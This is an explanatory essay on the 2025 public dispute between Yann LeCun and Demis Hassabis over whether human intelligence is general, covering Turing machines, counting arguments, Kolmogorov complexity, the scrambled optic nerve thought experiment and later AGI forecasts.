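# Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence, and whether it answers LeCun

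## The exchange of December 2025 and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence means the ability to learn or carry out many different kinds of task, rather than just one, such as chess. Most researchers take the human mind as the standard example. In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known people in the field, disagreed publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun held that it does not and that human intelligence is specialized. Hassabis answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, a more demanding concept from AI theory.

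At the time of the exchange, LeCun was the outgoing AI chief of Meta, a New York University professor and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026), published on 7 January, already called Meta his "former employer". According to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind, a post he gave up in August 2026, and had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

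### The exchange

LeCun had objected to the term for some time. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of a February 2025 talk in Paris in which he said his group at Meta preferred the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence" because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized".

LeCun was blunter on 15 December 2025, on the AI podcast The Information Bottleneck. He said the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS" because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and humans only look general to themselves. He called this apparent generality "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which people play poorly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* is the source of these quotations. It also reports that he was criticizing people who expect human-level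 AI within a year or two, an expectation he called "completely delusional". A clip of the remarks spread on X the next day.

Hassabis replied there on 22 December that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that brains are "extremely general". He granted that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree around what it is learning, and he connected this limit with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. But he argued that "in theory, in the Turing Machine sense", such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He counted both human brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks) as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found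 it amazing that humans had invented chess, and that Magnus Carlsen could play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

The phrase "flexible learning machine," which readers may also see given as Hassabis's description of the brain, is a press paraphrase. So is "highly general learning machines," which appears in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. Musk, who heads Tesla and the AI developer xAI, endorsed Hassabis's post the same day, writing "Demis is right."

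LeCun replied the same day, 22 December. He called the disagreement "largely one of vocabulary" and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level", because he considers humans extremely specialized. According to Benzinga's summary, he conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but argued that it is very inefficient at most computational problems when time and memory are limited. He added that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

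Two months later LeCun and three co-authors answered the charge of confusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that humans have neither general intelligence in Hassabis's sense nor universal intelligence.

### Artificial general intelligence

The word "general" in this dispute comes from the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularized. AGI has no agreed definition. Goldfeder and colleagues sort the existing definitions by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only to learn them, and by which tasks count. They list four possible answers for which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

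OpenAI's charter calls for systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard concerns what systems can do, and covers only work that people pay for. The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Goldfeder and colleagues quote a 2024 article in *Science* in which Hassabis described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". His December 2025 post replaces this human standard with everything computable, a far larger set, but requires only that a system could learn these things, not that it can already do them.

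Hassabis and LeCun still disagree about the term "general intelligence". Hassabis uses it to mean the capacity to learn any computable thing given enough time, memory and data, while LeCun considers it a misleading name for human-level intelligence. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave "universal intelligence" its settled technical meaning in 2007, defining it as an agent's average success over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. Hassabis did not define the term in his post.

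### Computable functions and Turing machines

In mathematics, a function pairs every possible input with one output. It is computable if some fixed step-by-step procedure produces the right output for every input in a finite number of steps. Multiplication is computable because the method children learn at school works for any two whole numbers, however long. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is also computable, even though a complete search might take billions of years, because the definition sets no time limit.

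Some functions are not computable. The standard example is determining whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Suppose a checker always got this right. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no perfect checker can exist. When Hassabis writes "anything computable", he excludes problems of this sort, for brains and machines alike.

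The British mathematician Alan Turing needed an exact definition of a step-by-step procedure before he could prove results like this, and in 1936 he supplied one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of rules. A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only three rules. It starts at the right-hand digit. If the square holds a 1, it writes 0 and moves one square to the left. If the square holds a 0, it writes 1 and stops. If the square is blank, it also writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 beside them to a 1, leaving 1100, which is twelve. Machines with longer lists of rules can do everything that mathematicians have so far recognized as computation.

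Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. Its tape holds a coded list of another machine's rules together with that machine's input, and it carries out those rules. A system with this ability is Turing complete, which means that, given unlimited memory and time, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The programming language Python is Turing complete, but a four-function calculator, which can't be programmed to sort a list of names, is not. A real laptop has finite memory, so it is only approximately Turing complete, which is presumably why Hassabis put "approximate" in front of "Turing Machines". Turing called his all-purpose machine "universal", which is confusing here because Hassabis ties its ability to *general* intelligence.

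A Turing-complete system may be able to do much less in practice than in principle. A person with a pen and unlimited paper could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and arrive at the same moves, but the first move might take longer than a lifetime. Here, generality in principle means what a system could learn if time, memory and data were unlimited, and generality under limits means the range of tasks it can learn to do well with a fixed amount of each. Hassabis's sentence about Turing machines concerns generality in principle, and LeCun's complaint about inefficiency concerns generality under limits.

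### Boolean functions

LeCun's other remark, that a brain can represent only a small fraction of functions, depends on counting Boolean functions. A Boolean function is a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible string of bits (0s and 1s) of a given length. Two bits can form four strings (00, 01, 10 and 11). The function AND gives yes for 11 and no for the other three, while OR gives no for 00 and yes for the rest. Specifying a function of two bits means choosing yes or no for each of the four strings, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such functions.

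There are 2^n strings of n bits, and therefore 2^(2^n) Boolean functions on them. Three bits give 256 functions, four give 65,536, and five give more than four billion. A black-and-white picture five pixels wide and five pixels high has 25 bits. A rule that separates pictures showing a letter T from all others is one of 2^33,554,432 possible functions, a number about ten million digits long.

All of these functions are computable, because a program can store a list of the results and look up the one it needs. For the five-by-five pictures, the list takes about four megabytes. For ten-by-ten pictures, it would have 2^100 entries, far more than all the storage in the world could hold. Counts like this one therefore bear on generality under limits, but they do not identify any function that a Turing machine with unlimited memory could not compute.

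### Kolmogorov complexity

A short rule can compute AND without a stored list. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, measures this difference between rule and list as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but their complexity is also low because a short program calculates them. A record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because the shortest program is little more than the record itself with an instruction to print it.

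Almost all strings are of the coin-toss kind. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The same holds for Boolean functions, because a function's results, written in order, form a string (0001 for AND on two bits). Nearly all Boolean functions on 25 bits therefore have no description much shorter than the full list of 33,554,432 results. The rule that picks out the letter T is a rare exception, as are most of the rules people find useful.

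An object's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but switching from one language to another changes it by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object. It is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can work it out for every string.

### Target distribution

A learner's target distribution is the range of problems it actually meets, together with how often each occurs. These problems are not a random draw from all possible functions. Suppose a mail-sorting machine reads handwritten digits correctly 99% of the time and handwritten letters 60% of the time. In a country where 95% of the characters in postcodes are digits, it gets about 97% of characters right. In a country where half of them are letters, the same machine gets about 80% right, because the target distribution is different.

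Hassabis used the term "target distribution" when he granted that a finite system must specialize around one. The term is more central to the argument of Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that better performance always rests on assumptions about the target distribution, so a learning method succeeds by fitting the problems it faces. LeCun argues that this distribution is narrow for humans.

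## LeCun's case that human intelligence is specialized

The variety of things people learn to do, such as cooking, flying aircraft and proving theorems, makes LeCun's claim sound odd at first, but it doesn't show that human intelligence is general. People list the tasks they can think of, and most of these are tasks that human minds can handle. Their lists would look complete to them however narrow the human range was.

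### The illusion of generality

LeCun argued most fully that human intelligence is specialized in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the transcript, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he says that "we can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension", so people who are good at everything they can imagine conclude that they are good at everything. Similarly, nobody notices a gap beside the violet in a rainbow, although bees can see light there.

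Intelligence tests do not correct the mistake. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who reaches a conclusion close to LeCun's, quotes Chollet on this point in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). Chollet observes that test designers include only tasks that humans can perform, since a question nobody could answer would be useless for comparing people. A high score on every part of such a test shows breadth within the human range, but not how large that range is.

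The argument overstates how unaware people are of their own limits. People can often describe tasks they can't do. Hardly anyone can picture a rotating four-dimensional cube, but mathematicians can calculate where its corners go. LeCun himself has to describe tasks beyond human ability to make his case. His argument gives people a good reason to distrust the feeling that their intelligence is general, but he needs other arguments to show that it is narrow.

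### LeCun's forecasts

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. "So it's the word general that I just don't agree with," he explains. His claim that human intelligence is specialized doesn't make human-level machines harder to build. If anything, a specialized mind should be easier to match than a general one.

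LeCun's doubts are about timing and method. In April 2017, he said researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, 2017). He was then using the term he now rejects, saying, "We're still quite far from building artificial general intelligence." By December 2025, he was calling forecasts of a year or two delusional. A month later, he said that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence, while Hassabis expected human-level AI in five to ten years (Fortune, 2026).

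LeCun was still making the argument about text at the end of November 2026. A Chinese technology report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), gives his arithmetic. A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has received 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun rounds both totals to about 100 terabytes.

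These are totals of raw data, and much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, so equal totals do not mean equal amounts to learn from. The comparison also has little bearing on models that learn from images and video as well as text. LeCun's claim about text is separate from his claim that human intelligence is specialized, and he could be right about one and wrong about the other.

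### Counting the functions a brain can represent

LeCun uses a counting argument to argue that human intelligence is narrow. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the visual cortex, which handles sight, receives a string of a million bits. Recognizing a pattern such as a face then amounts to computing a Boolean function of those bits.

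There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings, a number with 301,030 digits. There are therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions, or about 2^(10^301,030). In the 2019 interview, LeCun mistakenly gave the number of strings as the number of functions, which made his argument look weaker than it is.

A brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, the whole brain takes 3.2×10^15 bits to describe, so it can be in at most 2^(3.2×10^15) states and represent at most that many functions. The true number of functions is probably smaller, because many different settings of the synapses would produce the same behaviour.

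Dividing the number of possible functions by the number a brain can represent means subtracting 3.2×10^15 from the exponent 10^301,030. This takes a 16-digit number from one with about 300,000 digits, so the exponent barely changes. A brain can therefore represent only a negligible fraction of the possible functions, and LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to any finite memory, not only to brains. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states, and there are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, so a memory can hold any function of n bits only if N is at least 2^n. Each extra input bit doubles the memory required. A brain's 3.2×10^15 bits are enough for any function of 51 input bits, which needs 2^51 (about 2.3×10^15) bits, but not for every function of 52. That limit allows for black-and-white pictures of seven by seven pixels (49 bits)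 but not eight by eight (64 bits).

A machine with 10^24 bits of memory, about 300 million times as much, could store any rule on up to 79 input bits. That is enough for any rule about pictures of eight by eight pixels, but not nine by nine. Even a machine that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would be limited to 265 input bits, too few for a picture 17 pixels square. By this standard the human brain is ridiculously specialized, but so is a data centre or any other machine that anyone could build.

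LeCun accepts this consequence. He told Manyika that there "can never be a completely general intelligence", and the count is a sound argument for that. But it is a poor argument that *human* intelligence is especially narrow, because it applies equally to people, mice and supercomputers. Calling any of them specialized is useful only in comparison with something that could exist.

As with smaller Boolean functions, almost all the functions in LeCun's total are patternless and have no short description, and so are almost all the ones people are missing. Nobody could state such a task to a learner, or mark the learner's answers without a complete list of the 2^1,000,000 results.

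The count doesn't measure how much of that minority a brain covers. There are fewer than 2^(3.2×10^15) computer programs shorter than 3.2×10^15 bits, so by this count a brain might be able to represent every function that has a program that short, or hardly any of them. Its share of all possible functions would be equally small in both cases.

### LeCun's answer about entropy

LeCun's reply to the point about patternless functions is that people do run into the things they can't grasp, and that physicists "call that heat, or they call it entropy". His example is a container of gas. A few numbers, such as its pressure, volume and temperature, describe the gas well enough for most purposes, and a short equation connects them. A full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule, and a litre of air contains about 2.5×10^22 molecules. Entropy measures what the short description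 leaves out.

LeCun thinks it "very possible" that the molecules' motion has some strong structure that people are not wired to perceive. If so, calling something patternless may only describe a limitation of the observer. In the conversation with Manyika, he says more generally that under any measure of complexity, almost everything counts as random, apart from the few things that count as simple.

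But if this is true of any measure, a different kind of mind would not be much better off. If a program of 10^24 bits could simulate an alien with its own sense of what is simple, the alien's shortest description of a function could be at most about 10^24 bits shorter than a person's, as with a switch between programming languages. That difference is negligible compared with a list of 2^1,000,000 results, so nearly all the functions in LeCun's total would be noise to both the alien and the person.

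LeCun's reply is more convincing for patterns that have a short description but that people fail to notice. Yampolskiy lists several that AI systems had found by 2020. Some systems could work out a person's age, gender and smoking status from a picture of the back of the eye, and others could recover passwords from the sound of typing. He thinks people can't efficiently learn to do these things without computers.

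So the better way to argue for specialization is to find a task that has a manageable description but that people can't learn. LeCun offered a candidate in the same 2019 interview, just before his counting argument.

### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun asked Fridman to imagine a "pretty nasty trick" in which someone cuts the optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently connects each of the million fibres to a new, randomly chosen place. He said there was "no way in hell" that the visual cortex would learn to see as well as it normally does, even if the operation took place in infancy. He reasoned that neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, so after the operation, signals from two adjacent points in the world would reach distant neurons with no direct connection. The brain is wired for a world in which things near each other belong together, and LeCun called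 this specialization.

This argument is much better than the counting one, because the task requires little information. The first fibre can go to any of a million places, the second to any of the remaining 999,999, and so on. Specifying one arrangement takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes. A memory of 3.2×10^15 bits could store that 170 million times. LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, so they would send about this much data in a little over a second.

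The scramble also destroys no information, since a second device that put every fibre back in its place would restore normal sight. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the fibres from those points tend to be active together even after the scramble. A learner that tracked which fibres were active together could gradually work out the original layout.

If a child could not learn to see through the device, then, the cause would have to be the way the brain is built rather than the size of the problem. LeCun's claim that a child would fail is a prediction based on anatomy. Experiments on animals with rewired brains provide the nearest biological evidence, but researchers can try the scramble itself on artificial networks.

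### Scrambled pictures and artificial networks

LeCun compared the wiring of the visual cortex to a convolutional network, a type of network he helped to invent. Each unit in the early layers of such a network receives input from only a small area of the image. In *Perceiver* (2021), Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues at DeepMind, Hassabis's company, tested how scrambling the pixels affects convolutional and other networks. They applied the same random rearrangement to every photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

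| Network | How it treats the picture | Accuracy, normal pixels | Accuracy, scrambled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional, works on small areas | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| ViT-B-16 | Groups pixels into 16×16 patches, then compares all patches | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Transformer, on pictures reduced to 64×64 | Compares all pixels | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Perceiver, given each pixel's position | Draws on all pixels | 78.0% | 78.0% |
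| Perceiver, not given positions | Draws on all pixels | 70.9% | 70.9% |

The convolutional network lost almost half its accuracy on scrambled pictures, as LeCun would predict for a brain with similar wiring. The Perceiver and the plain Transformer lost none, because their designs don't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

But most of these tests were easier than LeCun's. In the first four rows, the researchers labelled each pixel with its position in the original photograph before scrambling the pixels. LeCun's nerve fibres have no such labels. Only the last version of the Perceiver had to learn the layout, and it scored 70.9%. The seven-point gap between the two Perceivers doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the version without them was also a simpler network that read the picture once instead of eight times.

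LeCun then co-authored *URLOST* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for the same problem. The system learns from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, all scrambled in the same way, without labels for their contents or any hint about the layout. It first measures how much information each pixel's value gives about every other pixel's, and groups the most closely related pixels. Then it hides some of the groups and learns to predict them from the rest. A simple classifier that used what the system had learned identified 86.4% of the scrambled pictures correctly. A standard method that relied on a convolutional network identified 90.7% of normal pictures and 47.9% of scrambled ones.

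The paper's opening fits poorly with the thought experiment. It calls dependence on a known, regular layout "a limitation not found in biological intelligence systems" and cites the eye as evidence. Light receptors are spread unevenly over the retina, yet the brain forms an accurate map of them, partly from experience. This does not contradict what LeCun said in 2019, because an uneven layout is much less disordered than a random one. But Yun and colleagues do credit the brain with some of the flexibility that LeCun denies it in his example.

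Later work has reduced the disadvantage of not knowing the layout. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, treated every pixel as a separate input and let the network learn where each one belonged. On the small pictures of CIFAR-100, their network reached 86.4%, against 83.7% for one of the same size that worked on two-by-two patches. On low-resolution ImageNet pictures, it was ahead by about one point or less at most sizes. Since the network starts with no information about the layout, applying one fixed scramble to every picture should make no difference to it. The drawback is the amount of computation, because a network that compares every input with every other makes about a million comparisons per layer for a picture of 1,024 pixels, and would make a trillion for the signals from one eye's nerve fibres.

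Two papers come even closer to LeCun's set-up. In *From Core to Detail* (2026), researchers trained a model on photographs of faces, with the 784 pixels of every photograph scrambled in the same way. After they put the pixels back in order, the model's features matched those of a model trained on normal faces, including separate features for eyes and mouth. The differences were no larger than those between two runs on normal faces. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) describes a method that recovers the layout itself. On handwritten digits of 225 and 729 pixels, it scored 0.995 and 0.947, where 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.94 when the researchers split the pixels into individual bits and scrambled those, which makes the input very like a bundle of on-off nerve fibres.

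Other networks still do badly on scrambled images. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) reports a test in which a network learned to remove noise from 100,000 scrambled faces. The best possible program would do equally well on scrambled and normal faces, since it could unscramble the picture, clean it and scramble it again. The network did much worse on the scrambled ones. This is the pattern LeCun has in mind, in which a learner's built-in biases keep it from finding a solution that is no harder to state than the one for normal faces.

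It also matters that LeCun's scramble never changes. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026), networks given a new arrangement at every training step never formed a stable map from input to position. If LeCun's device reshuffled the fibres every second, even the successful systems would probably fail.

LeCun was therefore right that scrambling the inputs severely handicaps a learner with local wiring, and his argument gives a plausible reason to expect the same of people. But several learning systems have learned the task from the pictures alone, though with far fewer inputs than the million fibres of an optic nerve. If people really can't learn it, then it is an orderly task that a physical machine can learn and a human brain can't, and the count could not provide an example of that.

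### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy, who works at the University of Louisville, uses examples like this to try to prove that human intelligence is not general. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so a single task that some other agent can learn and no human can is enough for the proof. Besides the retina pictures and the typing sounds, he mentions identifying a face from a recording of speech and using a light bulb as a microphone.

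The most telling example is one LeCun quotes from Chollet. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the very simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited point, even though the two tasks are almost equally easy to state. This shows a bias in how people approach the problem, but not that they can't learn it, since anyone could be taught the rule in a minute.

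The rest of the argument has the same problem. If machines do something that people don't, that doesn't prove people couldn't learn to do it. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast a person can process information, then showing that a task would take more than 120 years to learn. This would establish a limit on what people can learn in a lifetime, but it wouldn't affect Hassabis's claim, which is about generality given unlimited time.

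Yampolskiy's paper is only partly independent support for LeCun, because it opens with a quotation from him and reproduces the optic-nerve passage almost in full. Yampolskiy also thinks that an AI system could become truly general by combining all the specialized programs there are and choosing among them as needed, whereas LeCun says no system can be truly general.

Chollet draws a milder conclusion from the same examples. He treats generality as a spectrum and describes human intelligence as general "in a limited sense", within the range of human experience. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this as a contradiction in terms. But people use many words in this way. For example, they call a hospital general even though it does not treat every disease.

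Yampolskiy uses "general" and "universal" as synonyms, so Hassabis's complaint about confusing the two applies well to Yampolskiy's paper. It also applies to LeCun's count, which measures people against every possible function. It does not apply to the scrambled optic nerve example, where the only question is whether a brain could learn one more way of seeing.

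## Hassabis's case that brains are general without being universal

Hassabis accepts much of what LeCun says about human limits. In his post he grants that Carlsen may not play perfect chess, because Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time for each decision. But he rejects the conclusion LeCun draws from such examples.

### The argument against LeCun

Hassabis calls an intelligence general if it could learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. LeCun argues that because people are bad at many tasks, human intelligence is not general. This follows only if a general intelligence must be good at every task, and Hassabis does not think it must. A person who plays chess badly may be short of time and memory, so bad chess is not evidence that human intelligence lacks generality.

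This reply works if one accepts the definition, but it only removes a reason for thinking that human intelligence isn't general. Hassabis argues that it is general by comparing the brain to a Turing machine and pointing to what people have achieved with brains that evolved for other purposes.

Hassabis's definition also makes his claim hard to disprove, because he can say that anyone who fails at a task needed more time, memory or data. Only a failure that no amount of these could fix would count against his claim. LeCun's scrambled optic nerve example may be such a case, since LeCun blames the child's failure on the brain's wiring rather than a lack of experience. Hassabis's post doesn't mention that example.

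### What "universal" could mean

Hassabis accuses LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but Hassabis doesn't define universal intelligence. He might mean the ability to do every task as well as possible. If so, LeCun is right that humans lack it, but no finite system has it.

Hassabis might instead mean Legg and Hutter's measure of average success, which he surely knows, since Legg co-founded DeepMind with him. But even a mouse or a chess program gets some score on that measure, so saying that humans lack universal intelligence in this sense could only mean that they score low.

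Turing's all-purpose machine is "universal" in yet another sense. Hassabis's test of generality is very close to that sense, except that it involves learning instead of programming. He therefore defines general intelligence by a kind of universality, which makes his choice of words unfortunate.

The most sensible reading is that a general system could learn any computable task if it had the resources, while a universal one would do well at all of them. A new medical graduate could train as a surgeon, a psychiatrist or a radiologist, but no doctor is an expert in every specialty. This doesn't mean that medical graduates lack a general ability to learn medicine.

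### Approximate Turing machines

Hassabis made the same argument at more length in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He calls the brain "a biological approximation to a Turing machine" and says that in theory it could learn anything computable.

The comparison is natural because Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. With unlimited paper and patience, such a person could carry out any computation.

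But carrying out a computation is different from learning how to do it. Someone who follows a list of rules already has the rules, whereas a learner has to find them from examples. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but we don't call it intelligent for that reason. Hassabis also needs to show that a brain could find the right rules for any computable task, and the comparison with a Turing machine does not show that.

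His own remarks about AI show the gap. In the post he describes foundation models, like brains, as approximate Turing machines. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that he thought they still needed to be able to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, remember better over long periods, and reason and plan better. If brains and models are both approximate Turing machines but only brains have general intelligence, something else must make the difference. Much of his list concerns how well a system learns from limited experience, which is a matter of generality under limits.

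Hassabis also varies in how much generality he claims. He calls brains "extremely general" in the post and says in the *Daedalus* interview that they can learn "almost anything". In a talk at Stanford, transcribed by McDowell (2026), he says that human minds are "fully general". The word "extremely" suggests that generality comes in degrees, but a system is either Turing complete or it isn't.

He added at Stanford that most known things in the universe are computable, "non-quantum things" at least. A Turing machine can also simulate quantum systems to any desired accuracy, though the known methods may take far too long for large systems. His remark, made in passing during a live talk, blurs the difference between what a machine can compute at all and what it can compute in a reasonable time. Much of his disagreement with LeCun depends on that difference.

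### Specialization around a target distribution

In the *Daedalus* interview, Hassabis concedes that finite systems must specialize because "there is only so much time, memory, and information". Every brain is finite, so this is a large concession. He and LeCun therefore agree that real people are specialized and disagree about how much. LeCun says "extremely" and Hassabis says "some degree", but neither offers a measure that could settle the question.

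Hassabis and LeCun also mean different things by specialization. Hassabis is describing what happens when a system learns. A child who grows up in Japan specializes in Japanese, but would have learned Portuguese in Brazil. This doesn't undermine his claim that brains are general, because it depends on a brain that could have learned either language.

LeCun's optic nerve example is about wiring that exists before a child has learned much. Hassabis's concession covers this case only if evolution counts as the learner and the lives of early humans as the target distribution. The question is then how far human abilities extend beyond what evolution prepared people for, which Hassabis addresses with his point about hunting and gathering.

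### Chess, science and 747s

Hassabis points out that people invented chess and the rest of modern civilization, "from science to 747s". Being good at calculus or aircraft design did not help early humans leave more descendants, yet brains that evolved to find food and live in small groups can do both.

This is better evidence than the comparison with Turing machines because it concerns what brains have actually learned. It also shows how long an ability can go unused. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote a sentence or played chess. An observer who judged them by what they did would have underestimated what they could learn.

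LeCun could reply that people invent only what human minds can invent, so a list of inventions is bound to look impressive to humans. This reply works well against chess, because a game that nobody could learn would not have survived. Hassabis said at Stanford that games are useful for testing AI partly because people designed them to be "challenging or fun for other humans to play".

The objection is weaker when applied to science. Nobody designed gravity or the atom to suit human minds, yet physicists have found theories that predict their behaviour very accurately. LeCun's point still partly applies, because people notice only the scientific problems they can recognize. But science shows that human understanding extends well beyond the conditions in which the brain evolved, so it would support Hassabis's case better than chess does.

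This evidence also fits LeCun's own standard of intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in 2026 he quoted a saying, based on the views of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". By that standard, inventing science is a better sign of intelligence than playing chess well.

Another difficulty is that no single brain built civilization. No one person could design and make all the millions of parts in a 747. The people who designed and built it relied on writing, mathematics, machine tools and the work of earlier generations. Hassabis credits the brain's architecture, and all of these people did have human brains. But the example shows what many brains can do together over centuries, which may be much more than one brain could learn even in a very long life.

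### AGI and the human range

When Hassabis talks about building AGI, he uses a different standard from the one in his post. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind ("and I mean all", he said at Davos), including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

Hassabis takes the human mind as his reference point because it is "the only existence proof that we know of" that general intelligence is possible. This is a sensible reason for an engineer, since if a brain can do something, no law of nature forbids it, and a machine may be able to do it too. As an argument against LeCun, however, it assumes that human intelligence is general, which is the point in dispute. LeCun accepts that the brain proves human-level intelligence is possible.

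Hassabis says his definition is "closely related" to the concept of a Turing machine. A machine that matched every human ability would meet the standard in his post if humans could learn everything computable. If LeCun is right that they can't, the machine could still fall far short of that standard.

He also treats failures differently in people and in machines. He wants an AGI to be consistent, and he complains that a model that can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems can get elementary mathematics wrong if someone rephrases the question. He counts such gaps as evidence that a model isn't general, but he doesn't count playing chess badly against people. This is fair if AGI means matching the human range, since a machine that makes mistakes no human would make has not matched it. It is harder to justify if generality means what a system could learn with unlimited resources.

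### The Einstein test

Hassabis wants evidence of original discovery as well as consistency. In the *Daedalus* interview he suggests training an AI system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said "the answer is clearly no" for the systems of early 2026.

Reports of this "Einstein test" give different cutoff dates. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the cutoff as 1911. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) dates the proposal to February 2026 and describes a version with a cutoff of 1901, in which the system has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect, the jittering of small particles in a liquid, and E = mc².

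The versions test different things. A system trained on material up to 1910 would have to finish a project that Einstein had begun. It could read about special relativity and his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which was his starting point for general relativity. A system trained on material up to 1901 would have to solve several of these problems without any of his published work on them.

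Either version would be a severe test of originality but a poor test of generality, since almost every physicist alive in 1901 failed it and Hassabis does not conclude that their brains lacked general intelligence. He would probably answer that the test applies to an architecture, not an individual. He says that a fully general system must match "the entirety of what we know that brain architecture can do", and one human brain did discover relativity. Still, a machine that passed might be only a brilliant specialist in physics. Hassabis accepts that one success would not be enough. He also wants others, such as inventing a game as elegant as Go, and a thorough search for weaknesses.

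### His forecasts

Hassabis's expected date for AGI moved closer during 2026. At Davos in January, he gave it a 50% chance within the decade. In the Stanford talk, published in June, he expected it in 2030, give or take a year. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away, which 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) calls his most urgent forecast so far. That would mean 2028 or 2029, only a year or two earlier than his Stanford estimate.

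These forecasts are about machines that match the range of human abilities. They don't depend on whether a brain, or any machine, could learn everything computable. LeCun also expects machines to reach human level one day, so his disagreement with Hassabis about dates and methods has little to do with the distinction between general and universal intelligence.

### The natural-patterns conjecture

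Hassabis (2024) made a conjecture that bears more directly on LeCun's case in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*. He proposed that a classical learning algorithm, meaning one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one, can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". The word "efficiently" rules out the unlimited time that the claim in his post allows.

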